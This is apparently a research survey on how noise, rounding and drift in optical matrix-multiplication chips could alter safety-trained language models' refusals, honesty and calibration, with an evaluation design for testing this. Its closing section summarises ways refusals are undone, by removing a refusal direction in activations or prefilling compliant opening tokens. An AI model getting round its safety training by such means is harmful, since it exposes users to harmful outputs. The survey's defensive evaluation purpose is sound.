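# Analog optical chips and safety-trained language models: what hardware noise does to refusals, honesty and calibration

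## How an optoelectronic chip multiplies matrices, and where its errors come from

An optoelectronic accelerator is a chip or system that multiplies matrices with light and uses electronics to load the inputs, read the outputs and do the remaining operations. Engineers are interested in these machines because multiplying with light takes very little energy. A beam passes through a partly transparent element, and the brightness that comes out is the product of the incoming brightness and the fraction of light the element lets through. But brightness is an analog quantity. It fluctuates, leaks into neighbouring channels and drifts with temperature, so an optical chip gets every product slightly wrong, whereas a digital chip represents numbers as bits and gives the same answer each time it repeats the same operations.

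Language models would benefit from more efficient multiplication. Developers usually give these models safety training, a stage after pretraining that teaches them to decline harmful requests and answer truthfully, and then test the results on digital chips. If a company later runs the same model on an optical chip, the learned numbers stay the same, but almost everything the hardware computes from them is slightly off. The model may therefore no longer behave as it did in the developer's tests. Ordinary benchmarks would reveal a large loss of accuracy, but not whether the model had started to answer requests it used to decline. Its safety training could be more or less fragile than its accuracy. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published safety test of a language model running on an optical chip. We therefore have to rely on related evidence, and judging how well it applies requires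 some understanding of the errors these chips make.

### One matrix product, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of layers. The intermediate numbers are the network's activations. Matrix multiplication dominates the work, as Bhatta and Thakkar (2026), in *Green Light*, note in a study of the carbon footprint of photonic accelerators. Each output of a matrix product is a dot product,

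$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j$$

where the $x_j$ are incoming activations and the $w_{ij}$ are weights that the model learned in training. A matrix with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, small by today's standards, needs about 590,000 multiplications for every token.

*A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole signal chain, which starts with 8-bit integers in digital memory. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) turns each $x_j$ into a voltage. The voltage drives a modulator, which sets how much laser light gets through, so the brightness of beam $j$ represents $x_j$. The beam then crosses an element whose transparency represents $w_{ij}$, and this multiplies the two values. For example, if the beam carries 0.8 units of light and the element passes half of it, 0.4 units come out. All the beams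 that belong to output $i$ end on the same photodetector, which adds them up by producing a current proportional to the total light falling on it. An amplifier converts the small current into a voltage, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) converts the voltage back into an integer.

Brightness cannot go below zero, so designers need another way to represent negative numbers. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume a pair of detectors, one for positive and one for negative contributions, with electronics that subtract one current from the other. *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2024) splits weights and inputs into positive and negative parts and does four multiplications instead of one. *Lightening-Transformer* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) proposes encoding the sign in the phase of the light wave (the position of its crests), so that two beams reinforce or cancel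 each other where they meet.

The weighting element takes several forms. A Mach-Zehnder interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half by a fraction of a wavelength and recombines them, and the delay sets how much light leaves by each exit. Engineers connect many interferometers into a mesh that represents a whole matrix. Microring designs give each input its own wavelength, and a ring-shaped light guide tuned near that wavelength diverts an adjustable share of the light. Free-space systems send light through lenses and open air, and can handle vectors of a thousand elements or more at once. In Anderson and colleagues' set-up, a display shows the input vector, optics spread copies of it across a panel of pixels with adjustable transparency, and detectors collect the results.

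Larger optical circuits lose more light, which makes their results noisier. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put the loss in a heater-tuned splitter at 0.23 decibels. In a mesh with 64 inputs, a beam may cross 65 splitters, which leaves about 3% of its light. Ring banks avoid this long chain of splitters but are limited by the available spectrum. Each ring's resonance has to be about ten times wider than the signal it carries, which limits the banks to roughly 100 by 100.

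Model matrices are far larger than that, so the hardware cuts them into tiles and adds up the partial results digitally. Bhatta and Thakkar's designs process 128 elements at a time, so a 768-element dot product takes six optical readings, each with its own errors.

Most designs leave the rest of the transformer to digital circuits. Anderson and colleagues kept layer normalisation (which rescales activations to a standard spread), the nonlinear activation functions and the additions between layers at full digital precision. Bhatta and Thakkar also use a digital unit with look-up tables for softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions adding up to one. Designs differ more on how to handle attention, where the model multiplies activations by other activations, so the chip cannot set up either matrix in advance. Zhu and colleagues point out that an interferometer mesh needs about 1.5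 milliseconds of calculation on an ordinary processor before it can take on a new 12-by-12 matrix, which is a long time by optical standards, so their design modulates both matrices at high speed instead. Because of these differences, two optical chips may introduce errors into different parts of the same model.

Much of the evidence on how analog noise affects language models comes from a related technology, analog in-memory computing, which stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell. An input voltage drives a current through the cell in proportion to the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. The converters at either end do the same job as in an optical chip, so rounding and clipping errors are almost the same. Weight errors can differ more. A conductance written slightly wrong stays wrong from one token to the next. Some optical chips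 also hold their weights in place, using heaters or the phase-change materials found in certain memory chips, but others send the weights through a modulator for every operation and so make a new small encoding error each time. Photon noise and leakage between wavelengths have no direct equivalent in in-memory chips.

### Where the errors come in

Shot noise is the most basic source of error. Light arrives as photons, at random moments, and a detector that should collect $n$ of them in some interval will typically be off by about $\sqrt{n}$. The relative error is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or around 10% for 100 photons and 1% for 10,000, so halving it takes four times the light. Anderson and colleagues calculate that an output good to one part in 255, which is 8-bit precision, needs about 65,000 photons. That count is for the whole dot product, not for each multiplication in it. If a vector doubles in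 length and its numbers keep similar statistics, each element needs only half the light, which is why very large models look attractive for optics.

Thermal noise comes from the receiver, where heat moves electrons in the resistors and amplifiers, adding a small random current whether or not light arrives. Laser brightness also fluctuates, and the fluctuations grow in proportion to the signal. Large designs need optical amplifiers to make up for losses, and these add random light.

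Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026), in *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, combine these sources in a model of chips that use many wavelengths and many parallel paths at once. For a detector current $I$, the ratio of signal power to noise power has the form

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{S\,I^2}{A_0 + A_1 I + A_2 I^2}$$

Here $S$ depends on the data and on how deeply the modulators vary the light. $A_0$ represents noise that does not depend on the signal, mainly thermal noise. $A_1$ represents shot noise, whose power grows in proportion to the current, and $A_2$ represents laser flicker and crosstalk, whose power grows with the square of the current. As the light gets brighter, the $A_0$ and $A_1$ terms matter less and the ratio levels off at $S/A_2$, after which a stronger laser no longer improves precision.

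Crosstalk is light from one channel that ends up in the reading of another. The more wavelengths a chip packs into a band, and the faster each one carries new values, the more the channels overlap. In Morison and colleagues' model, the number of wavelengths times the rate per channel can reach about 1.06 terahertz at 4 bits of precision, but only 0.79 at 8 bits. A chip with 32 wavelengths and 32 billion values per second on each comes to 1.02 terahertz, just under the 4-bit limit but well over the 8-bit one. These limits are calculated, and Morison and colleagues also find that with present-day components, receivers and amplifiers usually limit precision first.

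Other errors come from components that are set or made inaccurately. A heater may hold an interferometer's phase slightly off target, or a splitter may be manufactured with an uneven split. These errors compound in a deep mesh because the light passes through many devices. Modulators also respond nonlinearly. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues keep the encoding error below about 2% by restricting their modulators to a narrow range of voltages, which gives up part of the available signal. In the free-space set-up of Anderson and colleagues, the darkest pixel still let through 2% of the light, so the hardware could not represent a weight of zero exactly.

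Temperature shifts all these settings. The chip company Lightmatter says in *A New Kind of Computer* that dedicated circuits actively stabilise each of the roughly one million photonic elements in its processor. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but it suggests how much effort stability takes. *LightMat-HP* (2026), which describes a photonic multiplication system built from commercial parts, lists drift of the modulator's operating point among the main limits on accuracy, along with nonlinearity, noise and converter resolution.

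The converters add the last errors. A converter with $b$ bits and a fixed range $R$ has $2^b$ levels, spaced $q = R/2^b$ apart, and rounds each value to the nearest level. The rounding error is at most $q/2$, and its root-mean-square size is $q/\sqrt{12}$. Values outside the range are clipped to the lowest or highest level. Widening the range reduces clipping but increases the rounding error. For 64 random inputs and weights between −1 and 1, the sum could lie anywhere from −64 to 64, but its standard deviation is only about 2.7. An 8-bit ADC that covered the full range would have steps of 0.5, which is about five steps per standard deviation. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues find it best to cut the range off at 3.1 standard deviations, which gives about 41 steps per standard deviation and an average error of 0.83%.

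Their optimum assumes uniformly distributed random numbers, but real activations may not be distributed that way. When Li, Chen and Mitra (2025), in *Hybrid Photonic-digital Accelerator for Attention Mechanism*, simulated a language-understanding model on a photonic design with 4-bit ADCs, about 15% of the signals exceeded the converters' range. With those values capped, accuracy was more than 20% lower than with 8-bit converters. To deal with this problem, Lightmatter gives each block of numbers a shared scale set by the largest of them, and amplifies the analog signal before the ADC so that small differences aren't lost in rounding. The amplification raises the risk of saturating the largest values.

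### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

A static error stays the same across tokens and prompts, as when a weight that should be 0.90 stays at 0.80. Dynamic noise, such as detector noise, changes randomly with each operation. A chip with only static errors runs a slightly altered model, which testers can examine like any other, though a second chip with different faults would need its own test. With dynamic noise, the same prompt can get different replies on the same chip, even if the software always picks the most likely next token, so a single run per prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

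| Source of error | How it behaves over time | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | Dynamic | More photons, averaging |
| Thermal noise | Dynamic | Stronger signal, averaging |
| Laser flicker, amplifier noise | Dynamic | Better components, averaging |
| Phase and weight-setting error | Static, if the weights stay in place | Calibration |
| Rounding of weights | Static | More bits |
| Rounding and clipping of activations | Repeats for the same input, differs between inputs | More bits, a better-chosen range |
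| Crosstalk | A fixed leak plus a part that depends on neighbouring data | Wider spacing, calibration of the fixed part |
| Temperature drift | Static over a short run, changing over a longer one | Active stabilisation, recalibration |

The lower rows do not fit either class cleanly. Drift is a particular problem for safety testing because a chip's weights change slightly if it warms up after the test.

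Anderson and colleagues show how to separate the two kinds of error on real hardware. They used plenty of light and averaged many repeats of each dot product to remove the shot noise, then treated any remaining deviation from the calibration line as the hardware's systematic error. It was between 1.3% and 6.0%, depending on the layer. But when they simulated a full model, they represented this repeatable error by adding Gaussian random numbers to the outputs, which reproduces its size and spread but not the fact that it repeats. This shortcut is fairly common. Zhu and colleagues combine imperfect couplers and detector noise into one random factor with a standard deviation of 5%. *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* (2026) models the physical noise sources as random fluctuations of the detector current, which is a natural choice for dynamic noise but doesn't account for badly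 set weights.

### Effective bits

Engineers like to compress all of this into one figure, the effective bits: the precision an analog result really has once its noise is counted. The usual formula starts from an ideal converter. Man, in *Quantization Noise*, a 2012 tutorial from the chipmaker Analog Devices, derives it by feeding the converter a sine wave that fills its range. With $N$ bits and step $q$, the wave has a root-mean-square size of $q\,2^N/(2\sqrt{2})$. The rounding error has a root-mean-square size of $q/\sqrt{12}$. Dividing the first by the second gives $2^N\sqrt{3/2}$, or $6.02N + 1.76$ in decibels (twenty times the base-ten logarithm of the ratio). Engineers then turn the formula round and put in the ratio that they measure on a real device, noise and all:

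$$\text{effective bits} = \frac{\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{dB}} - 1.76}{6.02}$$

A measured ratio of 50 decibels comes to 8.0 effective bits, and 25.8 decibels to 4.0. Every additional bit means halving the noise.

The derivation assumes that the rounding error is unrelated to the signal, which Man says is true in most cases above 6 bits. Many proposed optical chips work at about 4 bits, where the assumption is less reliable. Effective bits also describe any error as if it were rounding, so a chip with badly set weights and a chip with a noisy detector can have the same number of effective bits.

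Published precision figures also use different definitions. Morison and colleagues define an analog chip's effective bits as the resolution of an ideal converter with the same root-mean-square error. Most published demonstrations instead take the base-two logarithm of the full range divided by the noise. This omits the factor of $\sqrt{12}$ in the stricter definition and gives a figure 1.79 bits higher for the same hardware. One demonstration with a published precision of 4.3 bits has 2.5 by the stricter definition. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports one of the higher figures, about 8.2 effective bits on a 16-by-16 core after calibration of all 256 channels.

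Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues calculate that an analog processor matches a digital one with 4-bit weights once its noise is below 2.3% of the signal swing. At that point the average error is still about 7% of the average output. Experiments on models are needed to determine how many bits are enough.

### A dot product with numbers

Take four activations and four weights, all within the range −1 to 1:

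$$x = (0.80,\ -0.30,\ 0.55,\ 0.10), \qquad w = (0.50,\ 0.90,\ -0.20,\ 0.70)$$

The exact products are 0.40, −0.27, −0.11 and 0.07, which add up to 0.09. The sum is small because the positive and negative terms nearly cancel.

If the chip has 4-bit converters with a range of −1 to 1, the levels are 0.125 apart. The activations round to 0.75, −0.25, 0.50 and 0.125, and the weights round to 0.50, 0.875, −0.25 and 0.75. The sum is then 0.125, which is 39% too large, even though rounding changed no activation or weight by more than 0.05.

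The sum still has to pass through the ADC. Four products could add up to anything between −4 and 4, and a 4-bit ADC with that range has steps of 0.5, so it would read 0.125 as zero. With a range of −1 to 1, it reads 0.125 correctly, but it would read a true sum of 1.6 from a different input as 0.875.

The detector then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. Suppose three runs on identical inputs draw noise of +0.05, −0.07 and +0.08. The voltages then represent 0.175, 0.055 and 0.205, which the ADC rounds to 0.125, 0 and 0.25. This noise alone leaves 3.3 effective bits by the stricter definition and 5.1 by the looser one. Including the ADC's rounding lowers the stricter figure to 3.0.

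Unlike random noise, a static fault causes the same error on every run. If the second weight is 0.80 when it should be 0.875, the sum before the detector is 0.144 instead of 0.125. Averaging a hundred runs would reduce the random error tenfold but would not reduce this shift.

Near-cancellation also increases the relative error from shot noise. If separate detectors measure the positive and negative terms, they receive 0.47 and 0.38 units of light in the exact example. If a unit is 10,000 photons, the counts are 4,700 and 3,800, each with an uncertainty of about 1.5%. Their difference is 900 photons, with an uncertainty of about 92, or about 10%.

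Zhu and colleagues ran a more realistic version in circuit-simulation software, using 12-element vectors and random errors of 3% in brightness encoding and 2 degrees in phase. The result was off by 2.6% at 4-bit precision and 3.4% at 8-bit. Each figure comes from one random dot product, so the difference between them means little, but the sixteen times as many levels at 8-bit did not compensate for the noise.

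### Refusal, over-refusal, honesty and calibration

Testers can measure whether errors like these change a model's behavior by counting refusals, which are replies that decline the request. The harmful-request refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines, and higher is better. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it declines, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, and lower is better. The two rates should be read together, because a model that declined everything would get a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second.

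The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that get a reply judged harmful. On noisy hardware it can be well below 100% minus the refusal rate, because some replies are neither refusals nor harmful. Suppose a model gets 100 harmful prompts, declines 80, gives real help with 12 and produces garbled text for the other 8. Its refusal rate is 80% and its attack success rate is 12%. Heavy noise can lower the refusal rate just by making the model's replies incoherent, which is a different failure from making it comply with harmful requests.

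Honesty is harder to measure, because a model can be wrong without being dishonest. The usual approach is to ask the model a question without pressure, then ask again with some pressure in the prompt, such as a user who insists on a false claim. The honesty score is the share of cases in which the model keeps its own best answer. Truthfulness is a simpler measure. It is how often the model's statements are correct, and it overlaps with ordinary accuracy.

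Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated in words or computed from its output probabilities, and how often it is right. Testers commonly sort answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

where group $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ answers. If a model is 90% confident on a set of questions and gets 70% of them right, that group contributes a gap of 20 percentage points. A chip could lower accuracy and leave this figure alone, provided that confidence fell by the same amount.

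## Language models run on optical hardware: what has been measured

All of these measures require a language model that can refuse requests and answer questions, and most optical chips have never run one. Their builders usually test them on small images. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports benchmarks on handwritten digits and on small photographs in ten categories. Language models have been moved to optical hardware gradually, and a claim that one "runs on a photonic chip" can mean that the chip performs anything from a few sampled multiplications to nearly all of the model's multiplications.

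### From sampled products to whole networks

*Optical Transformers* is an early example, though its optics did not generate text. Anderson and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then ran individual dot products from one of the models on their set-up of display, pixels and detectors, which had fewer than 8 effective bits. The systematic error was 1% to 2% in the feed-forward blocks they tested, which process each token separately, but nearly 6% in the attention blocks, which combine information from different tokens.

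To estimate what such errors would do to a complete model, they simulated one and measured its perplexity, a standard score for how badly a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better. In the simulation, perplexity stayed within 1 point of the noise-free value unless the noise was very high. A separate simulation with shot noise and 8-bit rounding matched an 8-bit digital model once each multiplication used roughly 100 photons. Anderson and colleagues had fine-tuned these models at low precision beforehand, so a model without that fine-tuning might do worse.

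A tiny but complete language network ran on an optical core in September 2026. The experiments in *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* used BERT-mini, a four-layer network that assigns labels to texts, to sort news articles into four categories. The 16-by-16 core computed the main matrix products tile by tile, including those in attention, while electronics handled softmax, normalisation and the other steps.

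This experiment includes a rare comparison with the same network on digital hardware. The optical version labelled 90.5% of the articles correctly, and the digital version 93.0%. Accuracy on world news stayed at 96%, but sports fell from 98% to 94%, business from 86% to 82%, and science and technology from 92% to 90%. All eight category percentages are even, which would fit a test with 50 articles per category. If so, the optical version labelled only five fewer articles correctly out of 200, too few to conclude that the chip is worse at sports than at world news.

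In *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026) also tested a model that generates text, with 25.8 million parameters (learned numbers), trained on Wikipedia. Only two operations ran optically: the multiplication that scores how relevant each token is to every other token, and the one that uses those scores to combine information. The chip had about 5.0 to 5.4 effective bits of precision, and they included its measured errors when training their models.

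The chip correctly classified 90.24% of a set of clothing pictures and 93.71% of a set of traffic signs, within 1 to 2 percentage points of digital hardware. For the language model, Ning and colleagues give only samples of text, which stay on topic but drift in meaning and contain grammatical mistakes and false statements. They attribute these problems to a small model with limited training data. That is plausible, since a model of this size would write badly on any hardware, but the samples alone can't show how much the chip contributed. Measuring that would require running the same network on digital hardware with the same prompts and the same random draws, because the system picks each token partly at random.

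*Photonic sequential logic circuits for stateful intelligence* (2026) uses optical circuits for memory, not multiplication, in a small model that generates Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. The network runs digitally. When the context held fewer than eight characters, the text had many spelling errors. This result shows the effect of memory size and provides no evidence about noisy matrix products.

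### Lightmatter's processor and its number format

The best-known demonstration is Lightmatter's processor, described in "Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration" (*Nature*, April 2025). It has four optical cores of 128 by 128 elements in a package of six chips, and performs 65.5 trillion operations per second on about 80 watts (Dumé, 2025, *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*). Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* lists the workloads: the image classifier ResNet, the language-understanding model BERT, the small text generator NanoGPT (trained on Shakespeare), a program that plays Atari games, and a network that outlines animals in photographs.

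The processor's number format, adaptive block floating-point, has a large effect on its accuracy. Basumallik, Bunandar and colleagues at Lightmatter introduced it in *Adaptive Block Floating-Point for Analog Deep Learning Hardware* (2022). Over a fixed range of −1 to 1, 8-bit converters have levels 1/127 apart, or about 0.0079, so a weight of 0.005 would round to 0.0079, which is over 50% too large. To avoid this, the hardware divides each block of numbers by a shared scale, the block's largest absolute value. If that value is 0.02, the weight of 0.005 becomes 0.25, which rounds to 32/127. Digital circuits then multiply the result by 0.02, giving 0.00504.

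For one output $y_i$, the whole procedure is

$$y_i = \sum_j \frac{s^w_{ij}\,s^x_j}{G}\;Q\bigl(G\,\hat w_{ij}\cdot\hat x_j\bigr)$$

The sum runs over blocks. $\hat w_{ij}$ and $\hat x_j$ are the scaled and rounded blocks of weights and activations, $s^w_{ij}$ and $s^x_j$ are their scale factors, $G$ is the gain (amplification) before the ADC, and $Q$ is the ADC's rounding and clipping. The optics compute only the dot product inside the brackets. A dot product of 128 pairs of 8-bit numbers needs about 22 bits to represent exactly, far more than the ADC captures. Doubling the gain recovers one more low bit and loses one high bit. This usually helps, because dot products in neural networks seldom come near the top of the possible range.

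The format's weakness is that one very large number sets the scale for its whole block. If a block contains a 100 and the other values are around 1, the 8-bit levels are 0.79 apart and anything below 0.39 becomes zero. This is realistic for language models because, above roughly 6.7 billion parameters, some activations are often around a hundred times larger than typical ones (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*). BERT is much smaller than that, so good results with BERT do not guarantee good results with a modern chat model.

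Basumallik and colleagues simulated the format on six standard networks, including a large version of BERT that answers questions about a passage. With blocks of 8 numbers, all six lost less than 1% of their score. With blocks of 128, the width of the later chip's cores, four stayed within 1% of their original score at a suitable gain, and the other two needed fine-tuning.

Accounts of the real chip are harder to reconcile. Lightmatter says that, without fine-tuning, the chip's accuracies approach those of 32-bit digital systems. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing*, by Liu, Hua and colleagues (2026) at the competitor Lightelligence, reports 97.8% of digital accuracy for a ResNet on small photographs. According to heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently*, the chip reached 90% of a conventional processor's accuracy at classifying images, but just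 under 30% on questions in natural language.

The two image figures may come from different networks or data sets. The language figure is much more surprising, given the company's general claim and the earlier simulations. It is weak evidence, because it is second-hand and heise does not name the test behind it. If it is right, the same chip came close to digital accuracy on images but lost most of its ability to answer questions. Mario Chemnitz, a photonics researcher at the University of Jena who was not involved in the work, told heise that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough to judge the technology conclusively, and that the accuracy was still inadequate.

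Lightmatter now focuses on optical links between chips and expects its full photonic computing system in 2030 or later. Other companies are trying to deliver such systems sooner.

### The commercial systems of 2026

In April 2026 the Oxford company Lumai (2026) announced Iris Nova, a server that it says runs Meta's Llama language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in real time. The smaller model is about 300 times the size of Ning and colleagues' text generator. According to Lumai, an optical engine performs the core mathematical operations, digital processors handle control and software, and the system uses up to 90% less energy than conventional hardware. The announcement gives no figure for precision or accuracy.

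The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body, says it will install Lumai servers in a laboratory that tests new computing hardware on real workloads (*ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, Photonics Online, press release of 3 November). The non-profit CommonAI runs the laboratory.

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache. During decode, it writes the reply one token at a time and reads the cache at every step. In the same release, Lumai says its optical servers are meant mainly for prefill and recommends pairing them with ordinary chips for decode. It claims this combination has at least 16 times better energy efficiency than silicon alone.

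Splitting the work between optical prefill and digital decode could matter for safety, because analog errors enter while the model processes the request, and the digital chips then generate the reply from a slightly distorted cache. The effect of even a momentary fluctuation at a detector would stay in the cache until the reply is finished. This could be better than noise at every step, because decoding adds no new analog errors. It could also be worse, because the model has to detect a harmful request while processing the prompt. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

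The German company Q.ANT takes a different approach. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Runs Generative AI On Photonic Hardware* reports that the company showed an image generator and a forecasting model on an earlier processor in June. A language model followed on 17 November, on a system that combines the new NPU Gen 2+ with an AMD graphics processor. According to the company's press release, Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+*, the optical chip performs Fourier transforms in place of a computationally expensive attention layer. A Fourier transform rewrites a sequence as a sum of waves, so every output depends on every position in the input. It therefore mixes information between tokens, as attention does, but it uses the same fixed weights for every text, whereas attention computes new ones each time.

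Q.ANT has therefore changed the model as well as the hardware. If its version refused fewer harmful requests than the original, the cause could be the missing attention layer rather than the optics. A fair comparison would run the modified model twice, once with optical and once with digital Fourier transforms. Outsiders may be able to do at least part of this comparison, because Q.ANT offers developers software that simulates its processors on an ordinary computer and is extending it to the new chip's functions. The company plans to sell systems with the new processor in the second half of 2027.

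Patel and Singh judged in their August 2026 survey that photonic computing was promising but not yet ready for production at the scale of the largest models. The November announcements don't contradict this, since one is about an evaluation and the other is about a demonstration at a trade conference.

Both companies market their machines as energy-efficient, which gives customers a reason to accept low precision. Morison and colleagues also estimated the energy efficiency of their modelled chips, leaving out memory and cooling. The chips reached the range of NVIDIA's 8-bit chips, 2.8 to 4.5 trillion operations per second per watt, only at 2 effective bits. Even at that precision, an IBM research chip doing 2-bit digital arithmetic was about three times as efficient as the best photonic design. Lumai's optics work differently, so these numbers may not apply to its servers. But where higher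 precision uses more energy, operators will be tempted to lower it until some score visibly drops, and they will miss kinds of damage that the score doesn't measure.

### Why the existing scores cannot replace a safety test

As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a refusal rate, a truthfulness score or a calibration error for a language model running on optical hardware. Companies may have run such tests privately. The table lists the results available from the main demonstrations.

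| Source | Language model | Work done in light | Result on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | GPT-2 style, 12 layers | Sampled dot products | Errors of 1.3–6.0%; perplexity from simulation only |
| Lightmatter | BERT, NanoGPT | Matrix products | Just under 30% of digital accuracy on language questions, according to heise |
| Ning and colleagues | 25.8 million parameters | Two attention products | Samples of text |
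| *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* | BERT-mini | Main matrix products | 90.5% accuracy, against 93.0% digitally |
| Lumai | Llama 8B and 70B | "Core mathematical operations" | Claims about speed and energy |
| Photonics Online, for Q.ANT | A large language model | Fourier transforms | A demonstration |

Most of these models are unsuitable for safety testing. BERT assigns labels and does not hold conversations, and a generator trained only on Shakespeare never learned to refuse requests. The Llama models are the exception because Meta publishes them both as plain text predictors and in safety-trained versions, but Lumai did not specify in its announcement which version its server runs.

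A chip's good accuracy on images or film reviews doesn't show that it would also preserve refusals, because classification accuracy depends only on the top-ranked label. If the chip's noise reduces a classifier's confidence that a film review is positive from 95% to 60%, the label and the accuracy score stay the same, but a calibration test would detect the change. Accuracy also stays the same when changes cancel out. BERT-mini scored 96% on world news both optically and digitally, but it may have got different articles wrong each time. Similarly, if a model starts answering ten harmful requests and starts refusing ten others in a safety test, its refusal rate stays the same, though its developer would want to know about the first ten.

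Perplexity seems more suitable because it takes the probability of every token into account, but averaging over all of them can hide changes in refusals, which may depend on very few tokens. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 20 on a test text of 10,000 tokens. The text includes ten harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, and the model gives the first word of each refusal a probability of 90%. If noise reduces that probability to 10% in all ten cases and changes nothing else, the model goes from almost always starting a refusal to rarely doing so, yet its perplexity rises only from 20 to 20.04. Anderson and colleagues counted a model as performing well if its perplexity rose by less than 1. In this example, an increase of 1 would allow more than 200 such reversals. Their Wikipedia text contains few refusals, so perplexity measured on it would barely reflect the problem.

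Perplexity tests also supply the correct preceding text at every step, whereas in a real conversation the model continues from its own words. If noise makes it begin with "Sure" where it used to begin with "Sorry", the rest of the response follows from the changed opening, and perplexity tests don't measure this effect.

### What ARIA's laboratory could measure

The stated aims of the ARIA deployment are to assess the value of optical computing in a commercial data centre and its potential to save power. David Lewis, the agency's chief science and technology officer, says the laboratory can test that potential "openly and independently". The laboratory will also run optical machines alongside today's systems, so it will have the digital hardware needed for a safety comparison.

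The basic experiment would run the same safety-trained Llama model on an optical machine and an ordinary digital one, with the same prompts and random sampling switched off. The prompts would test refusal, over-refusal and honesty, and token probabilities on multiple-choice questions would give the calibration error. A third run, on a digital machine that rounds numbers to the optical engine's precision, would help separate the effect of rounding from that of analog noise and faults.

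Comparing the results prompt by prompt would be important. Suppose the digital machine refuses 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and the optical one refuses 930. If we compare only the totals, the difference is 2 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1, so it could be due to chance. But the laboratory would also know which prompts changed. Suppose 30 went from refusal to compliance and 10 went the other way, for a net change of 20. If switches in both directions were equally likely, the typical net change would be about $\sqrt{40}$, or 6 prompts, so 20 would be strong evidence of a real shift.

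Dynamic noise also requires running each prompt many times. If the optical machine refuses a certain request 95% of the time, with independent noise on each attempt, a user who sends that request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

For a system with optical prefill, testers could also compare the key-value cache with the one a digital machine produces from the same prompt. Even before the model generates any text, this would show how large the errors are and which layers they affect. The laboratory should publish the precision at which the optical engine ran along with the scores, since a refusal rate measured at 8 effective bits may not hold for the same server at 4 bits.

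## Theory: how a small numerical error can change a refusal

Until a laboratory runs that comparison, theory is the best guide to what it might find. Refusals seem to depend on a small part of what a model computes, so a small error in that part could undo a refusal, but most random errors affect other parts of the computation.

### Why refusals might be fragile

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to one direction in the activations of each model they studied. A direction is a fixed list of numbers, one per activation. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding the results shows how strongly the direction is present. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), the 2024 study's main experiment found that removing the direction suppressed refusals and adding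 it made the models decline harmless requests.

Finding such a direction takes little work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, gave a model 11 harmful and 11 harmless prompts, recorded the activations $h$ at the last token of each prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \overline{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They then scored 18 variants of three models by how closely their activations lined up with $r$. Variants with higher scores gave harmful answers less often, with a correlation of 0.93. But the score doesn't always rank individual models correctly. One Gemma variant scored lower than the official release, yet its attack success rate was 7.6%, against 23.0% for the release. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) also argue that several directions control refusal, so describing a single refusal direction is a simplification.

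Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens of a reply, which is why a switch from "Sorry" to "Sure" matters so much. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with harmful requests when it began the reply itself. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, an automated judge rated 18% of the results harmful.

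But a short window also gives dynamic noise fewer chances to cause a failure. Suppose noise has a 0.1% chance of causing a fatal mistake at each token that matters. A refusal settled in five tokens would then fail about 0.5% of the time, while a 200-token calculation in which every token matters would fail about 18% of the time. By this argument, noise should degrade long reasoning tasks before it degrades refusals.

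It may also matter which operations a chip performs in light. Zong and colleagues copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In one pair of models, copying the feed-forward weights restored 27 of 30 refusals on a set of harmful prompts, while copying the attention weights restored 10. In Anderson and colleagues' optical set-up, the feed-forward blocks had the smaller systematic errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because errors from the attention blocks are passed on to the feed-forward blocks.

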